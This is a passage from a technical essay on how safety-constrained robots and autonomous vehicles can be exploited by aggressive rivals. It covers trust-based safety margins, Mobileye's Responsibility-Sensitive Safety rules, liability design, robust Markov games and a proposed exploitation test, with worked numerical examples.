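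With m = 0.5, a robot that scores 0.8 and 0.9 gets a trust value of 0.27, and α rises. A robot that scores 0.2 and 0.1 gets −0.27, and α falls.

In a simulation, one hostile robot chased one of three cooperative robots while two other robots crossed the area, ignoring everyone else. The three cooperative robots stayed near their planned paths and reached their targets when they used trust-based margins, but strayed far from their paths and failed to arrive when α was fixed. This result comes from a single scenario, and its exact settings are unclear because the paper reports positive trust but gives m as 1.0, at which trust could never be positive.

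B could feign good behaviour by keeping clear of A until α has risen, and then cut in. Suppose the boats are 17 metres apart and A's α has doubled to 2. A may then approach at its top speed of 2 metres per second while B approaches at 1. If neither slowed down, they would reach the safety distance in 0.67 seconds, compared with 1.06 seconds at the speed that α = 1 allows. A sudden change of course also undermines the proof of safety, which assumes that robots move smoothly enough to predict. Parwana and colleagues do not analyse a rival that behaves this way. A designer could reduce the risk by letting α rise slowly and fall quickly, and by capping it at a level from which A can still stop.

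B can also do the opposite, which is simpler, and look dangerous. A then trusts B less and keeps further away, which gives B more room. Trust-based margins therefore make A less wasteful with considerate partners but can reward a rival for driving recklessly.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) study teams whose safety constraints involve several agents in *Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions*. Each agent estimates the states of the others and uses an adaptive parameter to adjust its own version of the constraint, so that meeting this version is enough to meet the original. They prove that the team stays safe among agents it does not control and illustrate the method in simulation. The proof covers only safety, so a rival could still profit by making the team move aside.

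### Rules of fault

Some accidents are impossible to prevent. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the example of a car on a highway with other cars on every side, which can do nothing to stop them from hitting it. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), was a proposal from the company Mobileye. Its goal is a car that never causes an accident, and it has five rules:

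1. Never run into the car ahead.
2. Never move in front of other cars recklessly.
3. "Right-of-way is given, not taken."
4. Take extra care where you cannot see far.
5. Prevent any accident that you can prevent without causing another.

RSS turns such rules into formulas with explicit assumptions about other drivers. If a car following another at speed v does not accelerate during its reaction time t, the gap it needs is

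vt + v²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

where b is how hard it will brake, v_f is the speed of the car in front, and B is the hardest braking it has to expect from that car. In the earlier braking example (20 metres per second, t = 0.5 seconds and b = 6 m/s²), the gap falls from 23.3 metres for B = 10 to 18.3 metres for B = 8. If B were unlimited, the gap would be 43.3 metres, as if the car in front were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values. If the official value is 8 and the driver in front brakes at 10, there may be a crash, but that driver is responsible for it.

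Such assumptions let a car take gaps that a worst-case constraint would forbid. In the earlier example, A could not cross between cars 50 metres apart because the next driver might accelerate at 3 m/s². If the rules let A assume that the driver will accelerate at no more than 1 m/s², it needs a gap of only 48 metres and can cross. This is deliberate. One of the RSS rules listed in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) is that a driver should not wait forever for a perfect gap before changing lanes. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the aim as separating acceptable assertive driving from unacceptable aggressive driving.

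If every car follows RSS, there are no collisions, but *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) points out that the safety proof assumes the other vehicles behave responsibly. If B takes A's right of way, the fifth rule obliges A to avoid the crash when it can do so without causing another. B still gets 2 and A gets nothing, though B is at fault. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues even want a car without priority to be able to merge as long as the car with priority can stop in time, which they consider crucial in dense traffic.

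RSS also does not define right of way or specify when it passes from one car to another, according to *A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency* (2019). Where no specific rule applies, most drivers decide who goes first by who can occupy the space faster and more easily, so a cautious vehicle will usually end up yielding.

A rule of fault could help A more if it changed which collisions count toward A's cost in training. So far, every collision has raised A's multiplier, including those that B caused on purpose. Suppose A has priority and its cost includes only collisions that are its own fault. B can then no longer raise the multiplier by going out of turn, and A yields only when yielding is in its own interest. B would have to go in 9.1% of encounters to take over the crossing, compared with 1.1% before. However, if B goes by accident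 in 2.5% of encounters, the vehicles collide in all of those encounters, and A's limit is still not violated. The fifth rule would prevent many of these crashes if A could see B in time to brake, but B would then get through again.

### Penalties from outside

*Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2019) models how the law could influence drivers like B. A lawmaker sets the liability rule, a manufacturer decides how good its vehicles' sensors are, and human drivers choose how careful to be. After a crash, the rule divides the loss according to how far each side fell short of a standard of care. In the paper's numerical examples, human drivers could become less careful when they perceived the road as safer, and a well-designed liability rule was crucial to improving overall welfare. These results come from a model, not from data on real drivers.

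Liability for crashes does little to deter B if A always yields, because no crash occurs. A fine for taking the right of way can deter B even without a crash. B gains 1 by going instead of yielding, so the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it must exceed 1. If the police catch one offence in a hundred, the fine must be more than 100 times B's gain. If A's cameras provided proof in half of all cases, a fine of just over twice the gain would be enough, but someone would have to review the recordings and decide who had priority.

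### Training for the worst case

A designer can also prepare A for conditions that are worse than those in training. In the robust Markov games introduced earlier, each agent i judges a joint policy π by its worst-case reward:

Vᵢ(π) = min E[Σ rᵢ | π, P] over all P in Uᵢ

P gives the probabilities of the next state, and the uncertainty set Uᵢ contains every P within a chosen distance of the training environment's. At a robust Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise its worst-case reward by changing only its own policy.

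The set can represent different kinds of surprise. Suppose that two joint actions are equally likely, that one leads to a state worth 0 and the other to a state worth 1, and that the worst case may shift half of the probability from one state to the other. With a separate set for each joint action, the worst-case values are 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25. If the agent first averages over what the others do, both states are equally likely and the worst case is 0. The first approach covers changes in the environment but assumes that the other agents keep to their policies. The second also lets the imagined opponent change the other agents' behaviour. Shi and colleagues take the second approach and argue that it matches how people deal with uncertainty about other players.

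Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the first approach does not require sampling every joint action either. The table compares the upper bounds for learning an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium with 100 states, 10 steps per episode, five actions per agent and worst cases that may shift 10% of the probability. It ignores constants and logarithms and supposes that each theorem applies at the given error ε:

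| Samples needed | 10 agents, ε = 1 | 10 agents, ε = 0.1 | 20 agents, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 5 × 10⁷ | 5 × 10⁹ | 10¹⁰ |
| Robust, sampling every joint action | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ | 10²² |
| Robust, Shi and colleagues | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Robust, Wang | 5 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁵ |

For ten agents, the two newer bounds are 1,000 and 10,000 times the ordinary one at ε = 1, and 100,000 and 1 million times at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.1, the bound for Wang's method is higher than the bound for sampling every joint action, and it becomes lower only with more agents. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) extends such guarantees to games with very many states by assuming a linear structure, and its bound also grows with 1/ε⁴.

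Robustness can also reduce reward. Suppose that B has always yielded, but A plans for B to go in up to 5% of encounters. To stay within its collision limit, A can then go in only 2% of encounters. If B keeps yielding, A earns 1.02 per encounter instead of the 2 it could have earned.

This kind of caution prepares A for a partner that turns out to be worse than expected, but it does not protect A from exploitation at the crossing. Even without a collision limit, an A that adds five percentage points to its estimate of how often B goes will start to yield once the unadjusted estimate passes 4.1%, instead of 9.1%. B can therefore take over the crossing more easily because A expects the worst.

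Training A against a rival that learns to maximise its own reward would address the problem more directly. A would learn which of its policies give B a reason to yield. It could learn, for example, that a short delay after each offence works better than backing off every time. But training cannot give A a threat that its constraint forbids, and training against known opponents did not stop the Go programs described earlier from losing to new ones.

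### A test for exploitation

The experiment proposed earlier lets both agents learn. To find out whether any of these remedies works, researchers could also test a finished agent as follows:

1. Train A with its constraint and then freeze it, so that its policy no longer changes.
2. Train a rival against the frozen A, giving the rival only the reward for its own task and none for causing harm.
3. Repeat both steps with a version of A trained without the constraint.
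4. Report the rival's gain, A's loss and A's violations, averaged over several training runs.

At the crossing, the outcome is easy to calculate. Suppose that A trains with a partner who goes in 2.5% of encounters. Without a constraint, A learns to go every time. With an average constraint, it learns to go in 4% of encounters, and with a worst-case constraint in 0.1%. The last row shows a version that goes in 10% of encounters as a threat:

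| Version of A | Rival learns to | Rival's reward | A's reward | Collisions with rival | Collisions with training partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | yield | 0 | 2 | 0% | 2.5% |
| Average constraint | go | 1.52 | −0.4 | 4% | 0.1% |
| Worst-case constraint | go | 1.99 | −0.01 | 0.1% | 0.0025% |
| Threat | yield | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0% | 0.25% |

With the average constraint, the rival gains 1.52 and A loses 2.4 compared with the unconstrained version. A also collides in 4% of encounters, 40 times its limit, although it stayed within the limit during training. The unconstrained version never collides with the trained rival, which learns to keep out of its way, but it breaks the limit with the original partner because it collides when that partner goes by accident. Reporting only one of these numbers could therefore make almost any version look good.

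The bridge experiment comes closest to this design. The rivals were people, and the two versions of the car differed only in how they responded to bullying. Both versions had to back off, so the experiment could measure the effect of the remedy but not that of the constraint itself.

A frozen policy can still react to past events, for example by punishing a rival in the next encounter or adjusting its trust. Testing such remedies requires many encounters per episode and a rival with memory, so that it can learn from the consequences. However, a rival cannot raise the multiplier of a frozen A, so only the earlier experiment can test for that. If the rival's reward against the constrained A is low, the researchers should train more rivals with different algorithms, in case the first one missed its best response.
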